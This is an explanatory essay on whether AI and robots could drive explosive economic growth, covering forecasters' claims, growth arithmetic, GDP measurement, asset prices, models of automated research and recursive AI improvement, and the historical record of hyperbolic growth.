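# Explosive economic growth from AI: the arguments, the historical record and what market prices imply

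## What does a forecast of explosive growth claim?

Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. Some AI researchers and company leaders expect artificial intelligence, working with robots, to push economic growth to 10, 30 or even 100 percent a year. Economists call the upper part of that range explosive growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) set the threshold at growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. World output rises with population as well as with income per person, and it now grows by about 3 percent a year, a tenth of Davidson's threshold. Davidson saw no sign that growth in rich countries was speeding up and some signs that it was slowing, so the case for explosive growth depends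 on what AI would change. Roughly, the supply of people grows slowly, but if machines could do people's work, firms could build them as fast as they could pay for them.

Later writers tightened the definition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count a year as explosive only if world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This rule excludes recoveries. If a war or pandemic cut world output by 40 percent and the economy regained the lost ground in a year, output would grow by two thirds without exceeding its earlier peak. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the advocate's side requires growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate for a decade or longer. A single year with output 31 percent above its earlier peak would pass the first two tests but fail this one.

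### From the intelligence explosion to the "compressed 21st century"

The idea predates economists' work on it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

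The word "singularity" has a separate origin, which the economist John Quiggin (2026) traces to conversations between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a 2005 book review reposted with a new introduction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 1993 expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then proposed a timetable and a mechanism. On Quiggin's account, Kurzweil argues that steady gains in computing produce machines that reason better than people, and that revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics then transform medicine, finance and the rest of the economy.

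Current forecasts from AI companies keep the second step in a more modest form. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He guessed that such a system would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He was very doubtful about a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments on cells and animals are hard to speed up and many have to be done in sequence. He also rejected the idea, which many people associate with the Singularity, that AI would transform the world in seconds or days.

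### Capability, output and infinity

Three different claims travel under these names, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The best-documented claim is that AI capability is progressing fast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a curve to the difficulty of the tasks that AI models could complete between 2019 and 2025, and found that it doubled about every seven months, which means it more than tripled each year. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, put the doubling time for a similar measure at about 3.6 months.

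A forecast of explosive growth covers everything people buy, including haircuts, houses and hospital care. The same trend in AI capabilities is compatible with very different rates of economic growth. O'Neill and colleagues collected GDP forecasts ranging from marginal gains to explosive growth, and they attribute most of the spread to whether a forecast assumes AI that can do nearly all human work and improve itself. The low forecasts instead extrapolate from recent models and slow adoption. Quiggin observed in 2005 that people who worked with computers felt they were living through unprecedented change, while the average American was spending more time in the car than a generation earlier. Quiggin's 2026 introduction argues that computing will take over the economy only if buyers respond to falling prices by spending more in total. If computation becomes ten times cheaper and buyers use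 ten times as much of it, they spend the same amount as before, and computing keeps the same share of the economy. Quiggin thinks a transformation confined to fields such as coding and mathematics is slightly more plausible than an economy-wide one, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

Amodei draws the same line between capability and output. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he noted that the computing power used for AI was growing threefold a year and said he did not believe the economy would grow by 300 percent. (A tripling is strictly growth of 200 percent, but the point stands.)

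A singularity in the mathematical sense is a stronger claim than either. Suppose an economy's growth rate doubles every time its output doubles. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, so the equation gives infinite output after 40 years. An economy that grows at a steady 30 percent never reaches infinite output, so a forecast of 30 percent growth does not depend on a singularity of this kind. Erdil and Besiroglu separately mention an intermediate case, in which growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date. This would happen if growth rose by one percentage point a year, from 3 percent to 4, then 5, and so on. "Economic singularity" here means a period in which growth keeps accelerating, whether or not the model reaches infinity. No real economy could produce an infinite amount of anything, so the date at which a model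 reaches infinity is best read as the point by which some limit left out of the equations must have taken effect.

### Who predicts what

The figures in circulation differ by a factor of ten or more, and some of them change when traced back.

Amodei's forecast is the lowest of the well-known ones. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) quote it as 10 to 15 percent a year, from a *New York Times* piece of February 2026. Their paper, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collects such predictions to argue against them. Amodei gave Patel a range of 10 to 20 percent the same month and said it came from *Machines of Loving Grace*. But the 20 percent in that essay applies to the developing world, and Amodei called it a "dream scenario". Half of it would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew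 about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century while catching up with richer countries. Countries already at the frontier would have to grow that fast without richer countries to catch up with.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the 2030s to fit the technological progress of the twentieth century into less than a decade, and wrote that growth could reach "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Two doublings a year is a fourfold increase, or growth of 300 percent, the figure Amodei dismissed. Aschenbrenner also cautioned that GDP might grow more slowly if rules required human lawyers and doctors after AI had overtaken them, if people preferred human nannies, or if society resisted the spread of robot factories. He expected the industrial explosion to go ahead wherever such barriers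 were removed, and thought military competition might remove them.

In a social media post endorsed by Elon Musk, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised readers to start "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s. Moll and Imas, who quote the post, take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year. But the quoted words don't specify how long each doubling would take. They are also consistent with a doubling every three years, which would require growth of about 26 percent a year.

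Aschenbrenner and Amodei say what growth "could" or "may" reach but give no probability. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century, and warn against holding that estimate confidently. Someone could accept those odds and still think a boom in the 2030s unlikely. Moll and Imas argue only about the near term. They expect AI capabilities to keep exploding, but consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet money that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

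### The arithmetic of growth

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large differences in the size of the economy over time. An economy growing at a yearly rate $g$ (0.02 for 2 percent) doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
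| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 |

The same arithmetic converts claims about compressed decades into growth rates. Fifty years of growth at 2 percent multiply output by 2.7. Achieving the same increase in 10 years takes growth of about 10 percent a year, in 7 years about 15 percent, and in 5 years about 22 percent. Amodei's 10 to 20 percent is therefore roughly the growth rate if the whole economy, and not only biology, went through fifty years of ordinary growth in five to ten years. A century of growth at 2 percent, a sevenfold increase, would take seven and a half years at 30 percent, which is close to what Aschenbrenner describes. The conversion assumes that faster science speeds up output growth one for one, which is the most disputed step.

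Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate that implies. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make people twice as rich, which sounds like a great deal. Making them ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make them a hundred times as rich as they are today. Moll and Imas suspect that most people's answers would imply much lower growth rates than the ones they give when asked for a rate directly.

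The later growth speeds up, the faster it must then be to meet a forecast's date. If an economy grows by 2 percent a year for the first five years, it has to grow by about 6 percent in each of the next ten to double within 15. Calculating the required rate is a useful check on any forecast with a date, but it cannot show that a large number is wrong, because a forecaster who expects robots to build robots may well mean that the economy will grow fiftyfold.

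### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, so it grows only when people produce more or better things. Every growth rate in this debate is, or should be, for real GDP.

GDP measures production, which differs from welfare in ways that matter for AI. It barely counts unpaid care and free software. A cheap pill that cures a cancer adds only its price to GDP, however much the extra years of life are worth to the patient, and it may even replace expensive treatment that added more. If Amodei is right about medicine, people could be far better off in ways that GDP largely misses, and Moll and Imas acknowledge that the statistics may not fully capture the gains from AI.

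New goods cause a deeper difficulty. Statisticians compare two years by weighing each product by its price, but a product that did not exist in the earlier year had no price then. The economist Phil Trammell said in a conversation published by the research group Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". It is an index that statisticians build from many separate comparisons, and the further apart two economies are, the less clear it is what "fifty times as much" means. To deal with this, Erdil and Besiroglu define output as what statistical agencies would report if they worked at least as well as those in today's rich countries, with new products included.

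GDP also doesn't measure who gets the output or what harm producing it does. Amodei told Patel that he worries about growth of 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places connected to it, with little change elsewhere. If a region with a tenth of world output grew by 50 percent and the rest by 3, world growth would look healthy, at 7.7 percent in the first year. O'Neill and colleagues argue that explosive growth could be an environmental catastrophe because production is closely tied to the use of energy and materials. They add that more income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. These objections concern whether explosive growth would be good and don't address whether it will happen.

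### Interest rates and asset prices

Market prices may be evidence about these forecasts, because investors can gain or lose money depending on future growth.

The real interest rate is the stated interest rate minus the inflation lenders expect, since they cannot know future inflation when they make the loan. If someone lends $100 for a year at 5 percent and prices rise by 3 percent, the $105 they get back buys only about 2 percent more than the $100 did, so their real return is about 2 percent. The yield on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, shows the real rate directly. The real rate measures how much more people can buy later if they lend their money instead of spending it now. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which tends to push the real rate up.

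The other idea is discounting. A bond or a share is a claim to future payments, and a buyer can compare it with lending the money safely. At a real interest rate of 2 percent, $82 grows to $100 in ten years, so a safe promise of $100 in ten years (in today's purchasing power) is worth $82 now. Buyers won't pay more than that, because they could get the same $100 by lending $82, and competition among them keeps the price from staying lower. At 10 percent, the same promise is worth $39.

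When the payment is uncertain, investors start from its expected value, the average of the possible payments weighted by their probabilities. A share with a one in ten chance of paying $1,000 and a nine in ten chance of paying $50 has an expected payment of $145, more than two thirds of which comes from the unlikely outcome. But investors value an extra dollar more in some futures than in others. It means more to someone who has lost a job in a slump than to someone whose income has just risen tenfold, so a payment that arrives only in a boom sells for less than its average would suggest. Explosive growth would therefore raise the price of a successful AI company's shares through larger profits, but lower it through higher interest rates and the small value of extra money to people who are already rich.

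## How could AI and robots make economic growth accelerate?

Economists summarise an economy with a production function, an equation that gives total output for any combination of labour and capital (machines, buildings, computers and so on). A standard one is

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output per year, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. The exponent $\alpha$ is roughly a third. If firms double their capital and the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26 percent ($2^{1/3} = 1.26$), much as a second laptop helps an office worker less than the first.

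These diminishing returns eventually stop growth that comes only from investment. Suppose people invest a share $s$ of output $Y$, and a share $\delta$ of the capital stock $K$ wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate $sY/K - \delta$. With $s = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.05$, growth reaches zero once a dollar of capital yields only 20 cents of output a year, because all investment is then needed to replace worn-out machines. Rich countries have kept growing because new technology has made each worker more productive, as Trammell and Korinek explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of the economic models.

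### Machines in place of workers

Now suppose firms can build machines, some mixture of AI and robots, that do everything a worker can do. Investment then adds workers as well as tools. Doubling both doubles output, so the diminishing returns disappear. People soon make up a tiny part of the total workforce, and the production function shrinks to

$$Y = AK$$

where $A$ is now the yearly output of one unit of capital. The capital stock grows by investment minus wear, which is $sAK - \delta K$. Dividing by $K$ gives the growth rate:

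$$g = sA - \delta$$

Nothing in this formula falls as the economy gets bigger, so investment alone can keep growth going.

The growth rate depends on $A$, the annual output per dollar of capital. In today's rich economies, that is roughly 33 cents. The formula then gives growth of 3.3 percent, about the world economy's current rate. Growth of 30 percent needs $A = (0.30 + 0.05)/0.25 = 1.4$, about four times today's figure.

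| Yearly output per $1 of capital | Time for a machine to produce its own cost | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3 years | 3.3% | 21 |
| $0.60 | 20 months | 10% | 7.3 |
| $1.40 | 9 months | 30% | 2.6 |
| $4.20 | 3 months | 100% | 1 |

So explosive growth requires machines that can replace workers and are also very cheap relative to what they produce. A higher investment rate would help. If people invested half of output, 70 cents of output per dollar of capital would be enough. Trammell and Korinek note that automation could raise or lower saving. But they show that under standard assumptions about savers, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if $A$ keeps rising.

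Erdil and Besiroglu argue that explosive growth has three drivers, one of which is a digital workforce that expands through investment. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ calculations per second and put the cost of hardware that could match it at about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain and each of these machines did the work of an average American, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output would grow by 30 percent a year, even without technological progress. That implies $1.50 of output per dollar of capital, close to the 1.4 above.

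The growth rate depends heavily on the cost per worker, and $15,000 covers a computer but not a robot body. In the formula, growth is proportional to the cost per worker raised to the power −0.7. Before subtracting depreciation, growth would be about 18 percent if robot bodies raised the cost to $30,000, and about 6 percent if they raised it to $150,000.

Firms would start replacing people at much higher prices than these. In a model Trammell and Korinek describe, firms build robots once a robot adds as much output per dollar as ordinary equipment. With the US figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use ($70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers) and a capital share of a third, that happens when a machine able to do a worker's whole job costs less than about $850,000. At that price the growth formula gives less than 2 percent, so machines could take over many jobs long before they were cheap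 enough to cause explosive growth. The break-even price also rises with wages, so Trammell and Korinek expect such machines to become profitable eventually even if they never get cheaper, provided someone can build them.

### How fast could robots copy themselves?

When machines are used to build more machines, Trammell and Korinek describe $A$ as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the machines also keep improving, they write, their number might double in the first year and triple in the second.

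Nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself without people, so doubling times have to be estimated from cost calculations or from similar industries. At Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent annual growth, the economy would double every 2.6 years. They also summarise a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which, once machines do most jobs, growth rises from 4.3 percent to around 40 percent a year, doubling the economy about every two years.

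AI chips have multiplied faster than this. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubled about every ten months over six years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer estimate of seven months for AI chips in general. But chipmakers draw money, staff and electricity from the rest of the economy. Information processing equipment is still less than 2 percent of US GDP, so spending on it can outgrow the economy for quite a while. If machines made up most of the economy, they could grow only as fast as their own output allowed. The estimates also include improvements in the chips, not just growth in their number, so they are an optimistic guide to how fast a whole economy could copy itself.

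Construction also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu find that their argument still holds if machines arrive a few years after the investment, with only a minor loss of growth. But the loss is larger when growth is faster. With an average delay of two years, and ignoring depreciation, growth $g$ solves $g(1 + 2g) = g_0$, where $g_0$ is growth without the delay. A rate of 30 percent falls to 21 percent, below the usual threshold for explosive growth, and a rate of 100 percent falls to 50 percent.

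Growth also depends on what the robots can do. Suppose they can build more robots but consumer services still need people, with capital and labour combining as in the first equation above. If the robot stock grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by only about 9 percent a year ($1.3^{1/3} = 1.09$).

### Why research needs more and more researchers

So far technology has stood still or improved by itself. Economists commonly model research with an equation for new ideas:

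$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\varphi}R^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the improvement in technology per year, $R$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent, because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. A high value means existing knowledge helps a lot, and a negative value means earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas.

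Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology, $cR^{\lambda}/A^{1-\varphi}$. If $\varphi$ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves. A constant number of researchers then produces slower and slower growth. For steady growth, research effort has to keep rising, and the two growth rates are linked by

$$g_A = r\,g_R, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}$$

The ratio $r$, the return to research, is the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles once. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that $r$ is about a third for the US economy. At that value, research effort must grow 3 percent a year for technology to grow 1 percent a year, and must increase eightfold for technology to double.

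Population growth and more years of education can supply extra researchers only slowly. AI could supply them much faster.

### When AI researchers improve AI

Let $A$ now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given computer can do, and suppose AI does all AI research. The stock of chips, $C$, is fixed. The amount of research effort is then $R = CA$, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the idea equation gives

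$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,C^{\lambda}A^{\varphi+\lambda}$$

and a growth rate proportional to $A^{\varphi+\lambda-1}$. Growth accelerates if $\varphi + \lambda > 1$, which is the same as $r > 1$. In words, a doubling of the software's efficiency doubles research effort, and the loop speeds up if that extra effort pays for more than one further doubling. If $r$ is below 1, automation still gives a boost, but the boost fades.

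Growth can accelerate gradually even past the threshold. With $\varphi = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by only 7 percent of its previous value.

Ord (2026) derives the same condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He points out that it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and doesn't include any increase in AI's intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AIs doing research could also work on making their successors smarter.

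*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate of $r$ for software and collects the earlier ones. The table shows these estimates alongside figures from Trammell and Korinek's review for the whole economy and for chips.

| Field | Return to research $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | about 0.33 | |
| The same, allowing for less able recruits as research expands | 0.6 | |
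| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer chips | 5 | |

The adjustment in the second row matters for AI because a company can run many copies of its best model, while a growing human research sector has to hire less able people. The figure for chips is probably too high because it does not account for any help chip research got from discoveries in other industries.

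Most of the software estimates are above 1, but only the one for language models has a range that excludes values below 1. Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in AI's efficiency on fixed tasks (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) by the yearly growth in staff at the leading laboratories (0.86). Cunningham and colleagues get almost exactly 1 because they put the growth of both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs at threefold a year. Using the tenfold yearly gain in efficiency that they also cite would give a return of about 2. Nobody outside the companies has the data to determine which estimate is right.

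### Is the loop already strong enough?

A return above 1 guarantees acceleration only if AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, better AI must raise total research effort by enough to keep the loop going. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether it does, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

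The best available comparison covers the 16 points gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by roughly half, which is too little to sustain the feedback loop. But they think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

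Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of research that a given computer supplies on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The simple equation merges the two. Running more copies of a model doesn't help with tasks it can't do, and better capability without better efficiency only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Both therefore have to improve fast enough for an explosion. Tadepalli's central estimates put the return at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, 49 percent of 200,000 simulated cases produced an explosion, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

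All these estimates come from years when computing power for experiments grew very fast, which is a weakness because the fixed-chips loop assumes that it stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If new ideas depend on large experiments, a huge staff of AI researchers would spend much of its time waiting for chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) names training data as another input that could slow progress. Attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing have been inconclusive.

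In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions the assumption that the exponent $\lambda$ is constant. A constant $\lambda$ implies that enough researchers could achieve any speed of progress. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, often several times over. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools raise the ceiling. A good simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers run tests in parallel. If the ceiling rises as fast as research effort, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise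 the growth rate once without making it accelerate. Nobody has good estimates of how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests estimating this by giving teams of AI agents of different sizes the same research problem and timing them.

### Why automating thought alone gives a weaker result

Suppose AI takes over research throughout the economy but people still have to do the physical work. Output then grows with technology and the number of workers, and the number of machines doing research grows with output. The economy-wide return to research is about a third, so this feedback loop fades if the population is constant. If the population is growing, technology grows faster than it would without automation, but not explosively. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate from a third of population growth to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5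 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent a year.

Growth could be much faster in the years before the long run. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. If the number of virtual researchers doubled every ten months, as the computing power of those chips has, research effort would grow 2.3-fold a year. At a return of one third, technology growth would then settle at about 32 percent a year. This would last only while the rest of the economy could keep supplying chips at that pace. The calculation also assumes that virtual researchers can replace every other input to research, including laboratories and field trials.

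Trammell and Korinek raise a related doubt, because many improvements come from experience of making and using things, and that experience grows with the economy, not with the number of virtual researchers. Very fast innovation may also weaken the incentive to innovate. An innovator earns profits only until someone comes up with something better, and that period could become too short to justify the investment. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe a case in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

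A software explosion could also be limited to a narrow range of skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the skills that improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only the narrow skills, which are easy to train because a computer can check the results. AI might then accelerate in coding and mathematics while the rest of the economy changed slowly. But narrow systems might discover better ways of learning that also worked for everything else. Trammell and Korinek likewise think automated research may matter most because it would lead sooner to machines that automate production.

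### Automating research and production together

The strongest results come from combining the two loops. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat production as a large number of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The outcome depends on how far automation goes, as Trammell and Korinek explain in their version of the model:

- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady. People concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so automation works like the ordinary technological progress of the past.
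- If machines do all production and technology improves at a constant rate, growth keeps accelerating but output never becomes infinite. With $A$ improving by 2 percent a year, growth of 30 percent would take 35 years to reach 65 percent.
- If machines do enough of both production and research, output reaches infinity at a finite date, even though people still do some of the work.

The third case has an exact condition. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. The whole chain multiplies a 1 percent improvement in technology into a rise of $1/(1-\alpha)$ percent in the capital stock, where $\alpha$ is the weight of machines in production. If machines have a weight $m$ in research, growth is hyperbolic when

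$$m\,r > 1 - \alpha$$

With $r$ at a third, fully automated research ($m = 1$) is enough only if machines also have a weight of more than two thirds in production. If their weight in production reached 90 percent, a weight of 30 percent in research would be enough. Today their weight in production is about a third, so $m$ would have to be above 2, which is impossible.

Erdil and Besiroglu call this driver increasing returns to scale. Once investment can expand every input, including the workforce, doubling the inputs doubles output even without new ideas, and the extra research raises output further. Using Bloom's estimate, they find that hyperbolic growth needs a weight of only 0.68 on machines in production, the same two-thirds threshold. They consider this argument fairly strong because the same theory accounts reasonably well for past growth, but they admit it might fail if institutions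 matter more than the number of workers and researchers.

Their remaining driver needs no feedback loop. If AI took over a large share of all tasks within a few years, output would rise very fast to a higher level, even if growth slowed afterward. For example, a tenfold rise in output over eight years is growth of about 33 percent a year.

Software and the wider economy are not the only places where loops can form. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that feed one another, together with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 percent, and a 1 percent improvement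 in chips speeds it up by 0.4 percent, with the same figures the other way round for chip research. Either field would fizzle out alone, since 0.7 is less than 1. Together they accelerate, because a 1 percent improvement in both speeds up research in both by 1.1 percent. (With more sectors, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds 1.)

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if tasks are automated fast enough. Their model shows that several feedback loops, each too weak to cause explosive growth alone, can cause it together. The six-year estimate should carry less weight than this result, because the simulation assumes software research is already fully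 automated and the date comes from equations whose values go to infinity.

### How long can growth keep accelerating?

Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, argues that these models reach infinity in finite time largely because they treat progress as continuous. AI actually improves in steps, as developers design a model, train it and use it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, AI can improve faster and faster, but it cannot reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of steps, each bringing a finite improvement, fit into the time available.

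Reaching infinity requires the cycles to shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into four years. But real cycles have minimum lengths. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, improving the training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. The fastest cycles affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the other parts don't improve.

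In his most plausible path, growth therefore starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth continues at a high but constant rate. If the shortest possible cycle were a month and each cycle improved AI by 10 percent, AI would improve about threefold every year. Eventually progress levels off at a ceiling, which could be due to chip design, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data, and might be far below any ultimate limit on intelligence.

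This also makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. If AI improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, the simple equations would suggest a path to infinity, but the same numbers would also fit a path that stays finite forever. The apparent shape of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. For example, progress in computer chess looks linear in the usual ratings but exponential in the odds of winning.

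Ord's argument is much less of a problem for forecasts of explosive growth than for forecasts of a singularity, because explosive growth doesn't have to approach infinity. But it can last only if the ceiling is high enough and the machines are cheap enough.

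## Does the history of growth point to another acceleration?

Growth of 30 percent a year would be unprecedented, as growth of 3 percent was when the world economy first reached it. According to the estimates Davidson uses, annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold rises took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a simple extrapolation puts the next one within decades, which would mean explosive growth this century. But income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, with no lasting acceleration, and extending that trend does not lead to explosive growth.

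### Growth that rises with size

The long record looks roughly like hyperbolic growth, in which a larger economy grows faster. The simplest equation for it is

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+s}$$

Here $Y$ is output and $a$ is a constant. Dividing by $Y$ gives the growth rate, $g = aY^{s}$, so $s$ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. The growth rate is constant if $s = 0$, while doubling the economy doubles its growth rate if $s = 1$.

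Any positive $s$ produces infinite output at a finite date. To find the date, divide both sides of the first equation by $Y^{1+s}$ and integrate from today's output $Y_0$:

$$Y = \left(Y_0^{-s} - a s t\right)^{-1/s}$$

The bracket shrinks steadily with time, and output becomes infinite when it hits zero. That happens after

$$t^{*} = \frac{Y_0^{-s}}{as} = \frac{1}{s\,g_0}$$

years, where $g_0$ is today's growth rate. For an economy growing by 3 percent a year with $s = 0.5$, this is $1/(0.5 \times 0.03)$, or about 67 years.

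| Years from now | Growth rate at that moment | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 6% | 4 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 |

On a hyperbolic curve, growth stays within its historical range for most of this period and becomes explosive only in the last seven years. A few decades of ordinary growth are therefore weak evidence against such a curve, unless growth isn't rising as the curve implies.

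### More people, more ideas

Researchers first applied the equation to population. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, as Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* In the best fit, $s$ was close to 1 and population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking. But they had a serious reason to think a larger population might grow faster, because crowding lets people copy one another's inventions even though it also makes them compete for resources.

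Population kept matching the curve for decades after its growth rate peaked. The rate reached 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved, whereas the curve required about 3 percent by 1994. Population was still slightly ahead of the curve that year, according to Willms, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) offers an economic explanation for the pattern, based on two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The second is that better technology leads to more people instead of richer people, because families grow whenever food is plentiful, until income per person falls back to its old level. The population's growth rate is then proportional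 to its size, which is the equation above with $s = 1$. Ashraf and Galor later found support for the second assumption. Between the years 1 and 1500, better technology and more productive land raised population density but had no significant effect on living standards.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Population growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. When he estimated the exponent $s$ from the data, he got 1.03 for the whole period and 1.22 without the 1970s and 1980s.

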